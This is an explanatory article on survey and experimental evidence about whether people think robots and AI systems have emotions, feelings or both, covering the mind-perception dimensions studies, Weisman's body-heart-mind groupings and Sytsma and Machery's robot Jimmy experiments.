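# Do people think machines have emotions, feelings or both? Evidence from surveys and experiments

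## Emotion, feeling and how researchers ask about them

Psychologists and experimental philosophers (philosophers who use surveys and experiments to study how people without philosophical training think) have asked members of the public whether robots, companies and AI systems can see, believe, be angry, feel angry or be in pain. A common summary of the answers is that people think machines have emotions, in the sense of judgements about what is good or bad for the machine, but do not feel anything. This matters to philosophers because they disagree about whether an emotion is a feeling, an evaluation or both, and they often appeal to common sense to settle the question.

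In *This robot stinks! Differences between perceived mistreatment of robot and computer partners* (Carlson, Lemmon and colleagues, 2017), small groups of volunteers chose which supplies to take into a lifeboat after an imagined shipwreck. A Nao, a tabletop humanoid robot, recorded each group's choices and, by design, got two of them wrong. In half of the groups, a planted participant responded with contempt, saying, "This robot is stupid, we should have just written our answers down." The robot played a scripted apology and hid its face in its arm, as if wiping away tears. An operator in another room chose its responses from a list. Other groups worked with a laptop that showed a similar face and followed the same script. Among the 80 people in the analysis, those who had worked with the robot rated it as much more emotionally capable than those who had worked with the laptop rated the laptop.

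"Emotionally capable" could mean that the robot with its face in its arm judges the insult to be bad for it, that it is angry, or that it feels angry. A person can consistently say that the robot makes this judgment but doesn't feel angry. It isn't obvious whether that person should then say the robot is angry.

People can feel sorry for a robot without attributing feelings to it. An attribution is a person's judgement that some being has a given mental state, whether or not the judgement is true. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed each of 201 people one of three videos, in which someone broke the legs of a spider-like robot, kicked a two-legged one, or struck and taunted a humanoid. One viewer of the spider video saw no problem, because the robot "can't feel any pain". Another wrote that the robot "has no feelings" but still found the video saddening.

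A feeling, or felt state, is a state that it feels like something to be in, such as the hurt of pain or the heat of anger. Philosophers use the term phenomenal consciousness for having felt states of any kind, including experiences of colour. An evaluative state, or appraisal, is a state of taking something to be good or bad for oneself in a certain way, for example as a danger, a loss or an insult. Evaluative states are a kind of intentional state, which is any mental state about something, such as a belief about the weather. "Intentional" here does not mean deliberate. Reuter reports in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness* that some philosophers treat pains and moods as purely felt, beliefs as purely intentional, and desires as both. Emotions such as fear, anger and joy are hard to place in this scheme. They usually have an object, which is the thing they are about, such as the ruling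 in "upset about the ruling". They also usually have a valence, meaning that they are pleasant or unpleasant for whoever has them.

### Three accounts of what an emotion is

Someone who meets a grizzly bear on a hiking path appraises it as dangerous, has a racing heart and an unpleasant feeling, and tends to flee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) uses this example to show that theorists disagree about which of these parts make the episode fear.

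Cognitive theorists identify an emotion with the appraisal, an evaluative judgement. On their account, to be angry at someone is to judge that this person has wronged you. Díaz, in *Experimental Philosophy of Emotion*, illustrates the reasoning with two guests at a party. One is afraid that Sarah came, because Sarah is aggressive, and the other is angry that she came, because nobody invited her. Both are reacting to Sarah's presence but evaluate it differently, so the evaluation seems to make one state fear and the other anger. Critics reply that people can judge a remark offensive and stay calm. Cognitive theorists therefore add that the matter must be important to the person judging and must concern that person. They should then predict that a machine that evaluates but does not feel can be angry, provided that the matter is important to the machine and concerns it. Some of them broaden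 "judgement" to include the felt heat of anger as well, but then the theory no longer predicts anything distinctive about an unfeeling machine.

In *Can machines have emotions?*, Vaidya (2024) applies the cognitive account to machines. Vaidya rejects what Vaidya calls the naïve argument, that machines cannot have emotions because emotions require the ability to feel and machines cannot feel. Vaidya argues that anger, at least, does not require feeling, and that an inorganic machine with general intelligence could be angry by making the judgements that constitute anger. Vaidya does not extend the account to rage because, in Vaidya's view, rage is essentially tied to a felt state.

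Somatic theorists identify emotions with perceptions of changes in one's own body. William James gave the classic version in 1884, arguing that we are afraid because we tremble, and that without the pounding heart and shallow breath no fear would remain. The physiologist Walter Cannon objected that fear and anger affect the body in much the same way, so bodily changes could not distinguish them. Díaz cites later experiments that weaken this objection. People read one of seven stories and coloured in, on outlines of a body, where they felt more or less activity. From the drawings alone, the researchers could identify the story 48% of the time, against 14% by chance. This supports the view that emotions have distinct bodily patterns, though it does not show that the patterns are the emotions. On James's theory, a machine that evaluates an insult but feels nothing has no emotion, however it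 behaves.

Componential theorists define an emotion as a combination of components. For the psychologist Klaus Scherer, it is a set of synchronised changes in "all or most" of five systems, which produce appraisal, bodily arousal, a tendency to act, outward expression and subjective feeling. The Nao has the outward expression. If it also appraised the insult and tended to withdraw, it would have three of the five components. That is a bare majority, so it might just qualify under Scherer's wording, although he was writing about organisms. A theorist who requires feeling would rule it out. The componential prediction is therefore the least definite of the three, and a machine that evaluates without feeling should probably count as a borderline case.

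Many recent philosophers combine these accounts. Peter Goldie, for instance, held that fear of slipping on ice is a feeling directed at the ice as dangerous, so the evaluation is itself felt. If Goldie is right, an unfeeling machine could classify the ice as a hazard but would not make the kind of evaluation that fear involves.

These theories of what emotions are matter for surveys only to the extent that one of them matches the folk concept of emotion, the concept used by people without training in philosophy or psychology. Researchers disagree about how much people's answers about machines reveal about that concept, and no single theory may match it. In *Distinguishing the Phenomenal from the Cognitive*, Reuter and Díaz argue that the dispute between feeling theorists and cognitive theorists rests on the false assumption that ordinary people do not distinguish emotional feelings from the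 cognitive side of emotion.

### The emotion-without-feeling claim

The emotion-without-feeling claim is that ordinary people attribute emotions to machines, in the sense of evaluative states, but deny that machines feel them. A study can provide evidence that people deny machines feelings without showing whether they attribute emotions to them.

An early experiment by the philosopher Bryce Huebner shows how easily this happens. Huebner told participants about a robot that acted exactly like a human. Scientific American reported that they were willing to say the robot believes triangles have three sides, but not that it "feels happy when it gets what it wants". This is evidence that people deny machines a feeling, but it isn't evidence that they grant machines an emotion, because a belief about triangles is an intentional state, not an emotion like joy or anger.

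To support the claim that people attribute emotions to machines, researchers need people to accept outright a sentence such as "the robot is angry". They also need some reason to think those people mean that the robot is evaluating something, and are not just describing angry-looking behaviour or using a figure of speech. To support the claim that people deny machines feelings, researchers need people to reject "the robot feels angry" because it attributes a feeling, not because the sentence is odd in some other way.

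### Why researchers do not simply ask about consciousness

Few respondents asked whether a robot is conscious would understand the word as philosophers do. Reuter counted 21,011 uses of "consciousness" in the Corpus of Contemporary American English, which has about a billion words, but roughly 13,000 of them came from academic articles and scientific blogs. Many of the others mean being awake, as in "knocked unconscious", so a respondent could reasonably answer that a robot is conscious because someone has switched it on. By comparison, "anger" appears 36,471 times in the corpus. In Childes, a database of conversations between children and their caregivers, Reuter found only one use of the word, by a nine-year-old reading a story about a dog who checks whether a sick rabbit is still conscious. The same database has 718 uses of "angry" and 4,348 of "hurt".

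Philosophers often offer "experience" as the everyday equivalent. Sytsma and Fischer tested this in *'Experience', Ordinary and Philosophical*. They drew random samples of about a hundred uses each of "experience" and "experiences" from non-academic texts, academic texts and philosophy journals, and sorted them by meaning. In the non-academic texts, "experience" mostly referred to knowledge or skill and where it came from (44%) or to events that someone took part in (41%). Only 3% of singular uses and 2% of plural uses referred to a mental state. These five uses all came from near-academic settings, such as a television interview with a professor. In the philosophy journals, 35% of singular uses and 75% of plural uses referred to a mental state. The samples are small, but the gap is far too wide to be due to chance.

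Sytsma and Fischer take the lack of an everyday word for phenomenal consciousness as a reason to doubt that there is any folk concept of it. The philosopher David Chalmers had already answered a similar argument, based on survey results, by pointing out that words and concepts seldom match one to one, so people may have the concept without a word reserved for it. Chalmers seems right about that, but survey writers lack an ordinary word to use in their questions whether or not people have the concept. Reuter thinks "feeling" is perhaps the most promising substitute, but English speakers do not normally say that they feel the colour of a tomato.

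Researchers avoid the problem by asking about particular states that have everyday names, such as pain, anger or joy. Some ask about many states and look at which ones people grant or deny together. A 2007 survey that did this found two dimensions, agency (roughly the capacity to plan and act) and experience (roughly the capacity to feel). But the meaning of the everyday names is also disputed. Someone asked "Is the robot angry?" can't tell whether "angry" refers to an evaluation, a feeling or a raised voice.

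### Vignettes, scales and averages

Most of the experiments use vignettes, short written cases that participants read before answering questions. Researchers typically write versions that differ in one respect and compare the answers. Díaz describes a series by Phillips and colleagues about a person who feels much pleasure and little pain and is very satisfied with life. The person leads a morally good life in one version and a morally bad one in the other. Participants were less willing to call the bad person happy, although the psychological description was the same. Phillips and colleagues concluded that the folk concept of happiness is partly moral. Díaz and Reuter think the judgment depends on whether happiness fits the situation, regardless of morality. A vignette can show that a difference matters to people, including the difference between a human and a robot, without showing why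 it matters.

Participants usually answer on a numbered scale, often from 1 to 7, and the labels at the ends affect what the numbers mean. Participants report whether the robot has the state if the scale runs from "clearly no" to "clearly yes", but they judge a sentence if it runs from "sounds weird" to "sounds natural". A sentence can sound natural because it is a familiar way of talking.

On a seven-point scale, the midpoint of 4 marks no leaning either way. Researchers commonly read an average reliably above 4 as a sign that people think the machine has the state, and an average reliably below 4 as a sign that they deny it. If "the robot is angry" averaged 3.4 and "the robot feels angry" averaged 2.4, people would on the whole be rejecting both sentences, the second more firmly. That would not support the emotion-without-feeling claim, even if the difference were highly significant.

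An average also doesn't show how spread out the answers are. If 100 people rate whether a robot is angry on a scale from 1 to 7 and all of them choose 4, the mean is 4 and everyone is undecided. If 50 choose 1 and 50 choose 7, the mean is still (50 × 1 + 50 × 7) / 100 = 4, but half the sample is sure the robot is not angry and the other half is sure it is. The standard deviation, which measures spread, is 0 in the first case and 3 in the second.

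Suppose the split group also rates whether the robot feels angry. Of the 50 people who circled 7 before, 25 do so again, and everyone else circles 1. The mean for feeling angry is (25 × 7 + 75 × 1) ÷ 100 = 2.5. Fifty people deny the robot both anger and the feeling of anger, 25 grant it both, and 25 think it is angry without feeling angry. A reader who saw only the two means, 4 and 2.5, might conclude that people in general find it easier to grant a robot anger than the feeling of anger. If the researchers had put the two questions to different groups, they could not have counted the 25 people who gave different answers.

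## How people sort mental capacities, and where emotions and robots fall

The terms "agency" and "experience" come from a survey in which people compared a robot with twelve other characters. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) examined whether people think others just have more or less mind, or think minds differ in more than one way.

Seven of the characters were living humans: a seven-week-old fetus, a five-month-old baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a pet dog, a wild chimpanzee, a woman who had recently died, God, and a "sociable" robot called Kismet. Respondents read that Kismet picks up social signals by sight and sound and responds with its gaze, facial expressions, posture and babbling.

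Each survey dealt with one question. People who chose the survey on pain, for example, saw the 13 characters in all 78 possible pairs and marked on a five-point scale which of the two was more capable of experiencing pain, with "both equally" in the middle. Eighteen surveys covered mental capacities in this way, and six more asked for personal judgements, such as which character the respondent liked more. Gray and colleagues analysed 2,399 completed surveys, about a hundred per question, from 2,040 people, some of whom took more than one. (Later accounts give different numbers of people. Science News' *Two dimensions of mind perception* reports 2,399, and Reuter reports "over 1200".) The respondents were volunteers recruited through links on research websites, and 70% of them were Christian.

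### How ratings become dimensions

Gray and colleagues averaged the answers to give each character a score on each capacity. They then applied a form of factor analysis, which finds a few dimensions that account for most of the differences in a large set of ratings. The invented ratings below, from 0 to 6, illustrate the method.

| Character | Hunger | Pain | Planning | Memory | Pride |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
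| Woman | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Frog | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Robot | 0 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Stapler | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hunger and pain rise and fall together across characters, with a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match. Planning and memory also correlate at 0.98. But hunger and planning correlate at 0, so knowing how hungry a character can get doesn't help predict how well it plans. Two numbers for each character, one for hunger and pain and one for planning and memory, can therefore replace the first four columns with little loss. These numbers are the character's scores on two dimensions.

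Pride, by contrast, correlates at 0.69 with both hunger and planning, so it belongs equally to both dimensions. Researchers express how strongly a capacity belongs to a dimension as a loading, which in the kind of analysis that Gray and colleagues used is the capacity's correlation with that dimension. The square of the loading is the share of the capacity's variation that the dimension accounts for. Researchers name the dimensions after the calculation, by looking at which capacities have the highest loadings and deciding what those have in common.

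### Agency, experience and the robot

Gray and colleagues found two dimensions, which they called experience and agency. Eleven capacities loaded more heavily on experience: hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. The other seven loaded more heavily on agency: self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought.

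Gray and colleagues report that experience accounted for 88% of the variance in the ratings and agency for 8%. Agency's share is so small because these percentages come from an early stage of the calculation, which finds the single dimension that captures the most variation and then a second that captures the most of what remains. A later step, called rotation, turns the two dimensions so that each capacity loads mainly on one of them, as far as possible. This leaves the total unchanged but divides it differently. Squaring and adding up the published loadings gives each dimension about 48% after rotation. The 88% means that scores on most capacities rose and fell together, so a single scale from less mind to more mind would have captured most of the differences between the characters.

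Gray and colleagues plotted the characters on a chart but did not print their scores. Other psychologists describe the robot as very low on experience and middling on agency. God also had little experience but much agency. According to Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007), normal adults ranked highest on both dimensions and the dead woman had neither, while the fetus and the man in a vegetative state had little agency and middling experience.

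These positions are all relative. Respondents judged whether Kismet is more or less capable of feeling pain than a frog or a baby, not whether it can feel pain at all. Someone who thought Kismet feels a little pain and someone who thought it feels none could both have chosen the frog over Kismet every time. The survey therefore shows that people ranked the robot near the bottom of this list for experience, but not how many would have denied that it feels anything.

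The two dimensions were also linked to different moral judgments. Respondents thought characters with more agency deserved more punishment if they caused a death (a correlation of 0.82), and said it would be more painful to harm characters with more experience (0.85). These links are a large part of why so many psychologists adopted the two dimensions.

### Where the emotions fell in 2007

Summaries of the survey usually place emotions under experience and the recognition of other people's emotions under agency. The loadings support this, but only narrowly in several cases.

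| Capacity | What respondents compared | Experience | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | "feeling afraid or fearful" | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Pain | "experiencing physical or emotional pain" | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Rage | "experiencing violent or uncontrolled anger" | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Pride | "experiencing pride" | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Embarrassment | "experiencing embarrassment" | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Joy | "experiencing joy" | 0.67 | 0.60 |
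| Emotion recognition | "understanding how others are feeling" | 0.54 | 0.83 |

Fear clearly groups with hunger and pain, and rage does so less clearly. Pride is split almost evenly, as in the invented ratings, with experience accounting for 50% of its variation and agency for 48%. Consciousness, which the survey defined as "having experiences and being aware of things", has the same loadings as pride. If the experience dimension were simply people's idea of phenomenal consciousness, consciousness should be one of the capacities that fit it most clearly.

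The place of emotion recognition does not support the emotion-without-feeling claim, because recognising an emotion is different from having one. A program can sort photographs of faces into sad and cheerful without being sad or cheerful itself. The emotions themselves are more relevant. If people thought of fear as an assessment of danger that requires no feeling, fear should have leaned towards planning and thought, but it leaned the other way. Joy, pride and embarrassment are too close to the middle to be evidence either way.

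The survey's wording weakens even the evidence on fear. Respondents compared characters on "feeling afraid" and "experiencing joy", so someone who believes that a machine can be afraid without feeling afraid had no way to say so, and would reasonably have ranked the robot low. The survey is good evidence about which beings people think can feel fear, but not about whether people think a being can have the emotion without the feeling.

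### Comparing beings or comparing capacities

Ten years later, *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (Weisman, Dweck and Markman, 2017) accepted the survey's result but disputed how psychologists had interpreted it. Each respondent in 2007 had compared many characters on a single capacity. Those who judged joy ranked the characters in much the same order as those who judged pain, but that doesn't show that anyone thinks joy and pain are closely related. If one group ranked animals by weight and another by lifespan, the two lists would be fairly similar, with elephants near the top and mice near the bottom. This wouldn't mean that people think of weight and lifespan as the same sort of thing.

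Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2016), in *Varieties of experience*, raised a statistical concern about the 2007 analysis, which used only 13 characters scored on 18 capacities. Statisticians advise having many more observations than variables. Weisman and colleagues argued that with so few characters, the analysis was unlikely to find much more than one dimension, whatever people actually think.

The two dimensions are nevertheless easy to reproduce. When Weisman and colleagues repeated the survey with 248 people, they found agency and experience again, although pride, embarrassment and rage now loaded slightly more on agency. They also ran the paired comparisons with 549 people and a list of 40 capacities, and again found two dimensions. Anger loaded almost equally on agency (0.61) and experience (0.58). People do seem to rank beings along something like these two dimensions, but most emotions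 seem to fit either one about equally well.

### Body, heart and mind

To study how people connect the capacities, Weisman and colleagues reversed the task. Each participant saw a photograph of one being, with only a label such as "a robot", and rated it on all 40 capacities from 0 (not at all capable) to 6 (highly capable). In the first study, 200 people rated a beetle and 205 rated a robot, pictured as Sony's small humanoid Qrio. The researchers chose these two because they expected people to disagree about them, and they could not find patterns in the ratings without disagreement. They repeated the study with 406 people, then had 200 people rate the beetle and the robot side by side, and then had 431 people each rate one of 21 things, from a stapler to a human adult.

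All four studies produced three groupings, which Weisman and colleagues called body, heart and mind. Body covers physical sensations such as hunger, pain and tiredness. Heart covers social emotions such as guilt and pride, together with moral abilities such as telling right from wrong. Mind covers perception and thinking, such as seeing, remembering and making choices. These are the loadings of some emotions in the first study, with pain and seeing for comparison:

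| Capacity | Body | Heart | Mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiencing pain | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Experiencing fear | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Getting angry | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| Feeling happy | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Experiencing joy | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Feeling love | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| Experiencing guilt | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Experiencing pride | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| Feeling embarrassed | 0.20 | 0.85 | −0.02 |
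| Seeing things | 0.35 | −0.08 | 0.63 |

Emotions are therefore divided between body and heart. Fear belongs with the body, guilt and pride with the heart, and anger, happiness and joy with both. Where some emotions fall depends on which beings people are asked about. In the study with 21 beings, joy, happiness and love all loaded more on body than on heart, probably because the list included dogs, elephants and babies, which people tend to credit with both happiness and hunger.

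The body and heart groupings both include feelings. The heart items included "feeling embarrassed", "feeling depressed" and "feeling disrespected", which are as much about feeling as the body item "feeling nauseated" is. Weisman and colleagues treat all three groupings as containing varieties of experience. Their participants separated hunger from guilt, but both can be felt, so the split between body and heart does not show that people think of emotions as lacking feeling.

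Some of the results do fit a cognitive theory of emotion, though. The heart grouping also contained "holding beliefs" (0.77), telling right from wrong and exercising self-restraint, and "reasoning about things" belonged almost as much to heart (0.49) as to mind (0.56). Weisman and colleagues suspect that participants took "beliefs" to mean moral convictions. Reuter suggests that we should expect three groupings if mental states can be felt, intentional or both, and that emotions are good candidates for being both, which would fit the mixture in the heart grouping. On that reading, people see guilt as both an evaluation and a feeling. That is closer to Goldie's view than to a view on which the evaluation could occur in an unfeeling machine.

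### The robot's ratings

In their 2016 report, Weisman and colleagues wrote that participants saw the robot as having "virtually no capacity" for bodily experiences. Participants rated it notably higher on many perceptual and cognitive abilities, and higher on some social-emotional capacities too. The 2007 dimensions of experience and agency would have hidden some of this. Participants strongly agreed that the robot could see things and sense temperatures, which sound like experience, but denied that it had free will or could tell right from wrong, which sound like agency. A well-known experiment on seeing red also involves a robot that people think can see but not feel pain.

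A later reanalysis, *Emotions as the product of body and mind* (Weisman, Dweck and Markman, 2021), allows a direct comparison of the robot's three scores. Each score is the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, of the six capacities most typical of that grouping. The heart average always included pride, love and guilt, while fear counted towards the body. In the three studies of beetles and robots, the robot's mind score was 0.55 to 0.59 higher than its heart and body scores, which differed from each other by at most 0.02. Since the body score was close to zero, the heart score must have been too, and any higher social-emotional ratings must have been for capacities outside the six in the heart average.

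These ratings count against the emotion-without-feeling claim. If people readily granted robots emotions while denying them sensations, the heart score should have been well above the body score. Instead, people were on average as unwilling to credit a robot with guilt, pride and love as with hunger and pain. The wording again weakens this evidence, because a person could refuse to say that a robot is capable of "experiencing guilt" and still be willing to call it guilty or angry.

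Weisman and colleagues then compared ratings of all the beings across six samples of adults (1,758 people). Very few people rated a being's heart above its body (4–11%, depending on the sample) or above its mind (1–4%). Heart scores were highest among people who credited the being with both body and mind. When people gave a being no bodily sensations, giving it more perception and thought did not raise its heart score. Weisman and colleagues infer a folk theory in which emotions arise from sensation and cognition together, and they compare it to scientific theories that combine bodily responses with appraisals. On this theory, a robot has no emotions because it has cognition but no bodily sensations.

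The inference is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if people merely thought guilt and pride were rarer than hunger and sight, without thinking that guilt depends on either. The low percentages may also hide a minority who rated the robot's heart above its body. In the studies that used only a beetle and a robot, half of the assessments were of the robot, so the share of people who rated it this way could be up to twice the share in the whole sample. In the sample with the highest figure, that might be one person in five.

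In one of the studies, 200 children aged seven to nine rated either a beetle or a robot by answering "no", "kinda" or "yes". By the same calculation, they scored the robot about 0.16 higher on heart (pride, love, guilt, sadness, joy and happiness) than on body, whereas adults who rated the same capacities scored it slightly lower on heart. Many of these children apparently thought that a robot could be somewhat happy or sad without ever being hungry or in pain, though they may well have supposed that it feels its sadness.

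Other research on robots matches the adults' ratings for body and mind but is less settled about heart. *Extraordinary entities* (Weisman, 2022) reviewed studies in which people of all ages were comfortable treating robots as able to plan, remember and reason, and nearly everyone except very young children agreed that robots are not alive. The evidence was mixed on whether people see robots as having social and emotional lives, and their views seemed to vary with age, culture and period.

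### How far the groupings depend on the questions

The number of groupings, and where emotions fall in them, changes with the list of capacities. *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?* (Malle, 2019) objected that many of the 2007 capacities loaded about equally on both dimensions, and that agency combined dissimilar capacities such as memory, morality and self-control. Malle had 148 students each rate one of 16 agents, such as a rabbit, a large company or "the most advanced robot in 2050", on 28 capacities. The ratings formed three groupings, which Malle called affect, moral and mental regulation, and reality interaction. The last covers perceiving, knowing, remembering and communicating.

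In this study, anger and joy went with hunger and pain under affect, but shame went with having values, believing and deliberating. In a second study, 415 people rated an adult, a two-year-old, a cat or a home care robot on 54 capacities, and compassion and gratitude joined anger, pain and hunger under affect. Malle therefore doubts the labels "body" and "heart" from the earlier research, in which almost half of the strongest body items were basic emotions such as fear and anger, and the heart items included moral abilities. The shame result is the closest in any of these studies to grouping an emotion with thought and apart from sensation, but it concerns one emotion in one fairly small sample.

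Malle also asked two groups of about a hundred people which capacities they would want in a home robot. This time, unpleasant states such as anger and stress formed their own grouping, while pleasant social emotions joined the moral capacities. Presumably people would like a grateful and honest robot but not an angry one. Because the split reflects what people want from robots, it isn't evidence that gratitude and anger are different kinds of mental state.

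Culture also affects how people group mental capacities. Weisman and other researchers put similar questions to people at five field sites chosen for their range of religious traditions, according to Inverse's *Sunday Scaries*. Bodily sensation and cognition formed groupings across cultures, but emotion formed a separate one only in some of them. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) summarize the research as showing that people typically perceive one, two or three dimensions of mind, so the number is still unsettled.

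Whether people group felt states together may depend on which states a survey names. Weisman's participants grouped seeing and hearing with remembering and choosing, and not with other felt states such as pain. But Reuter reports that in studies by Malle, by Ozdemir, and by Sytsma and Snater, dreaming and vivid imagining grouped more closely with other felt states. Weisman's result may therefore not mean that ordinary people lack a general notion of felt states. Sytsma and Snater, for example, asked people what an exact physical duplicate of themselves would be capable of. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.25 for feeling pain when injured and 3.98 for having dreams.

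Reuter's explanation is that "seeing" directs attention to the object seen, whereas a dream has no object in front of the dreamer, so people think about what dreaming is like. If that is right, how people group a mental state depends on whether the question draws their attention to the state's object or to the experience of being in that state. The same could be true of emotions, since "angry about the insult" draws attention to the insult and "feeling angry" to the experience, but the surveys that covered many capacities did not compare such pairs of phrases.

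### What people expect to go together

These groupings should be read carefully because they depend on which beings people rate. In the first study of beetles and robots, "doing computations" loaded at −0.73 on body, surely because people think robots calculate but don't get hungry, and think the reverse of beetles. With 21 beings to rate, it loaded most heavily on heart, at 0.51, alongside guilt and embarrassment. People don't regard arithmetic as a social emotion, but these capacities group together because human adults can do sums and feel guilty, while staplers and frogs can do neither.

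Experiments can test whether people infer one capacity from another, though such an inference is still a belief about which capacities go together. Pauketat and colleagues told participants that an AI was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Calling it sentient made it seem more autonomous, and this effect was larger than the effect of calling it autonomous on how sentient it seemed.

People can rate two traits almost identically while thinking they are different things. People who know some anatomy expect any animal with a heart to have kidneys, so their ratings of a hundred creatures on both would match almost perfectly, though none of them would think that a heart is a kidney or that having one is the same as having the other. Fear and pain may be related in this way. One person might deny that robots feel fear because they think fear is a feeling. Another might think fear is a judgement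 about danger, but that only creatures that can be hurt have anything to be afraid of. Both would give a robot the same ratings for fear and pain, even though they disagree about what fear is.

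## Seeing red and feeling pain: a robot granted one and denied the other

Philosophers class seeing red and feeling pain together because both are felt states. If ordinary people have the same idea of felt states, they should presumably treat the two alike when they judge a simple machine. Sytsma and Machery (2009) tested this with a robot called Jimmy in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*. People without philosophical training tended to say that Jimmy saw red but did not feel pain.

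Jimmy is a robot with a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms, modeled on Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute developed in the late 1960s. In one vignette, Jimmy is in a room with a red, a blue and a green box and follows an instruction to put the red box in front of the door. In another, the red box gives Jimmy an electric shock, and he doesn't try to move it again. Some participants read the same stories about Timmy, a normal undergraduate. Each participant read one story and answered one question, such as "Did Jimmy see red?" or "Did Timmy feel pain?", on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") through 4 ("not sure") to 7 ("clearly yes").

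Sytsma and Machery ran the study on a website and analysed answers from 372 philosophers and 231 other people. They counted anyone with some graduate training in philosophy, or with a completed or current undergraduate major in it, as a philosopher, so the group included students. They excluded 68 more people, some for leaving out details about themselves and some for misunderstanding the story, for example by taking "see red" to mean "be angry". These were the average ratings:

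| Group | Student saw red | Student felt pain | Robot saw red | Robot felt pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-philosophers | 5.98 | 6.15 | 5.15 | 2.54 |
| Philosophers | 5.90 | 6.44 | 3.48 | 2.02 |

All eight averages differ reliably from the midpoint of 4. Non-philosophers rated the robot 2.61 points higher for seeing red than for feeling pain, which is about 1.4 standard deviations and a very large difference. (Sytsma and Machery put it at 0.87, which doesn't fit the averages and standard deviations they report.)

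Non-philosophers did not all agree about the robot, though. Their ratings had standard deviations of 1.85 for seeing red and 1.99 for feeling pain, which are too large for everyone to have answered on the same side of the midpoint. Some must have thought that the robot felt pain, and some that it did not see red.

### Why the robot and the student behave alike

People might deny that something is in pain simply because it doesn't do what creatures in pain do. Sytsma and Machery raised this problem in an earlier article about an experiment comparing individuals with companies. A company can hire staff but can't go for a walk, so people may judge its mental states differently because of what it does, even if they have no view about what it feels. Jimmy and Timmy behave identically, so if people say that Timmy felt pain and Jimmy didn't, they can't be relying on behaviour alone.

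Although Jimmy the robot and Timmy the student behave the same way, Jimmy has a different kind of body, and participants know that people build robots to do particular jobs. Each story is also the same for both characters, but the red story differs from the pain story. A robot that picks out the red box is presumably registering its colour somehow, whereas a robot that leaves a box alone after an electric shock might just have broken down. Readers can use what they know about people and electric shocks to interpret Timmy's behaviour, but they have no such knowledge about Jimmy.

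### From the ratings to the concept

Sytsma and Machery's argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Seeing red and feeling pain are both standard examples of phenomenally conscious states.
2. If ordinary people had the philosophers' concept of phenomenal consciousness, they would treat these two states alike in judging a simple robot, as philosophers do.
3. Ordinary people do not treat them alike, because they say that the robot sees red and deny that it feels pain.
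4. Therefore ordinary people do not have the philosophers' concept.

They use this conclusion against a claim philosophers often make, that phenomenal consciousness is obvious to anyone who has seen a colour or felt a pain. Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, collects several examples of the claim. In one, Philip Goff writes that almost everyone believes there is something it is like to be a hamster, but nothing it is like to be a rock. If phenomenal consciousness were that obvious, people without training in philosophy should have the concept too.

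The second step is open to doubt, because a person can have a concept that covers two states and still think that a particular being has only one of them. Some people are born with a rare condition that stops them feeling pain, but they can still see red. Someone can believe this and still think that pain and seeing red are both felt. A participant could have thought of Jimmy in the same way, as having a visual experience of the box but no capacity for pain. Probably few people think of a simple robot like that, but the ratings alone don't rule it out.

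The philosophers' ratings also pose a problem for the second step. They rated the robot 1.46 points higher for seeing red than for feeling pain (about 0.8 standard deviations). Sytsma and Machery count this as treating the states alike because both averages are below 4. But these participants presumably had the concept of phenomenal consciousness, so something other than lacking it must explain the difference in their ratings, and it may explain part of the non-philosophers' larger difference.

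The finding has held up well. A project to repeat 40 studies in experimental philosophy included this one, and laypeople were again more likely than philosophers to say that the robot saw red. The philosopher Brian Talbot objected that people had answered without thinking, and that only their considered judgements were relevant to the argument. Sytsma's *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* describes three experiments that he and Machery ran in reply, using a blue box because "seeing red" can also mean being angry. In one, participants solved three puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and those who did better were no more or less likely to say that Jimmy saw blue. In another, the puzzles came first, to put people in a reflective mood. In the third, participants read the story from a very bad printout, which was meant to slow them down. In all three, most people said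 that Jimmy saw blue. In a further study, participants said that Jimmy could see but not feel pain, whether or not it had a screen showing a face with changing expressions.

### Pleasant and unpleasant states

Sytsma and Machery's first suggestion was that people group states by valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant they are, rather than by whether they are felt. On this account, people are willing to attribute neutral states to a robot but not pleasant or unpleasant ones. Pain is unpleasant for whoever has it, while seeing a red box is normally neutral.

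Smell offers a way to test this, because smelling is a form of perception, like seeing, but many smells are pleasant or disgusting. People should agree that Jimmy smells a banana if they credit robots with perception in general, but should be less willing to agree if their judgments depend on valence.

In their second study, Sytsma and Machery asked non-philosophers about the smell of banana and about anger. In the third, 177 people in a classroom setting read about banana, vomit or isoamyl acetate. Isoamyl acetate smells of bananas, but most people don't know the name and so don't know whether the chemical smells nice.

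| Smell | Student | Robot | Standard deviation for robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana (second study) | 5.83 | 3.89 | 2.42 |
| Banana (third study) | 5.62 | 4.11 | 1.98 |
| Vomit (third study) | 5.48 | 4.15 | 2.30 |
| Isoamyl acetate (third study) | 5.68 | 5.31 | 2.13 |

The robot's rating for smelling the unfamiliar chemical is close to its rating for seeing red, and its ratings for the familiar smells are near the midpoint. This is roughly what the valence account predicts, because people can't regard an unfamiliar smell as pleasant or unpleasant and so have no reason to deny that a robot smells it.

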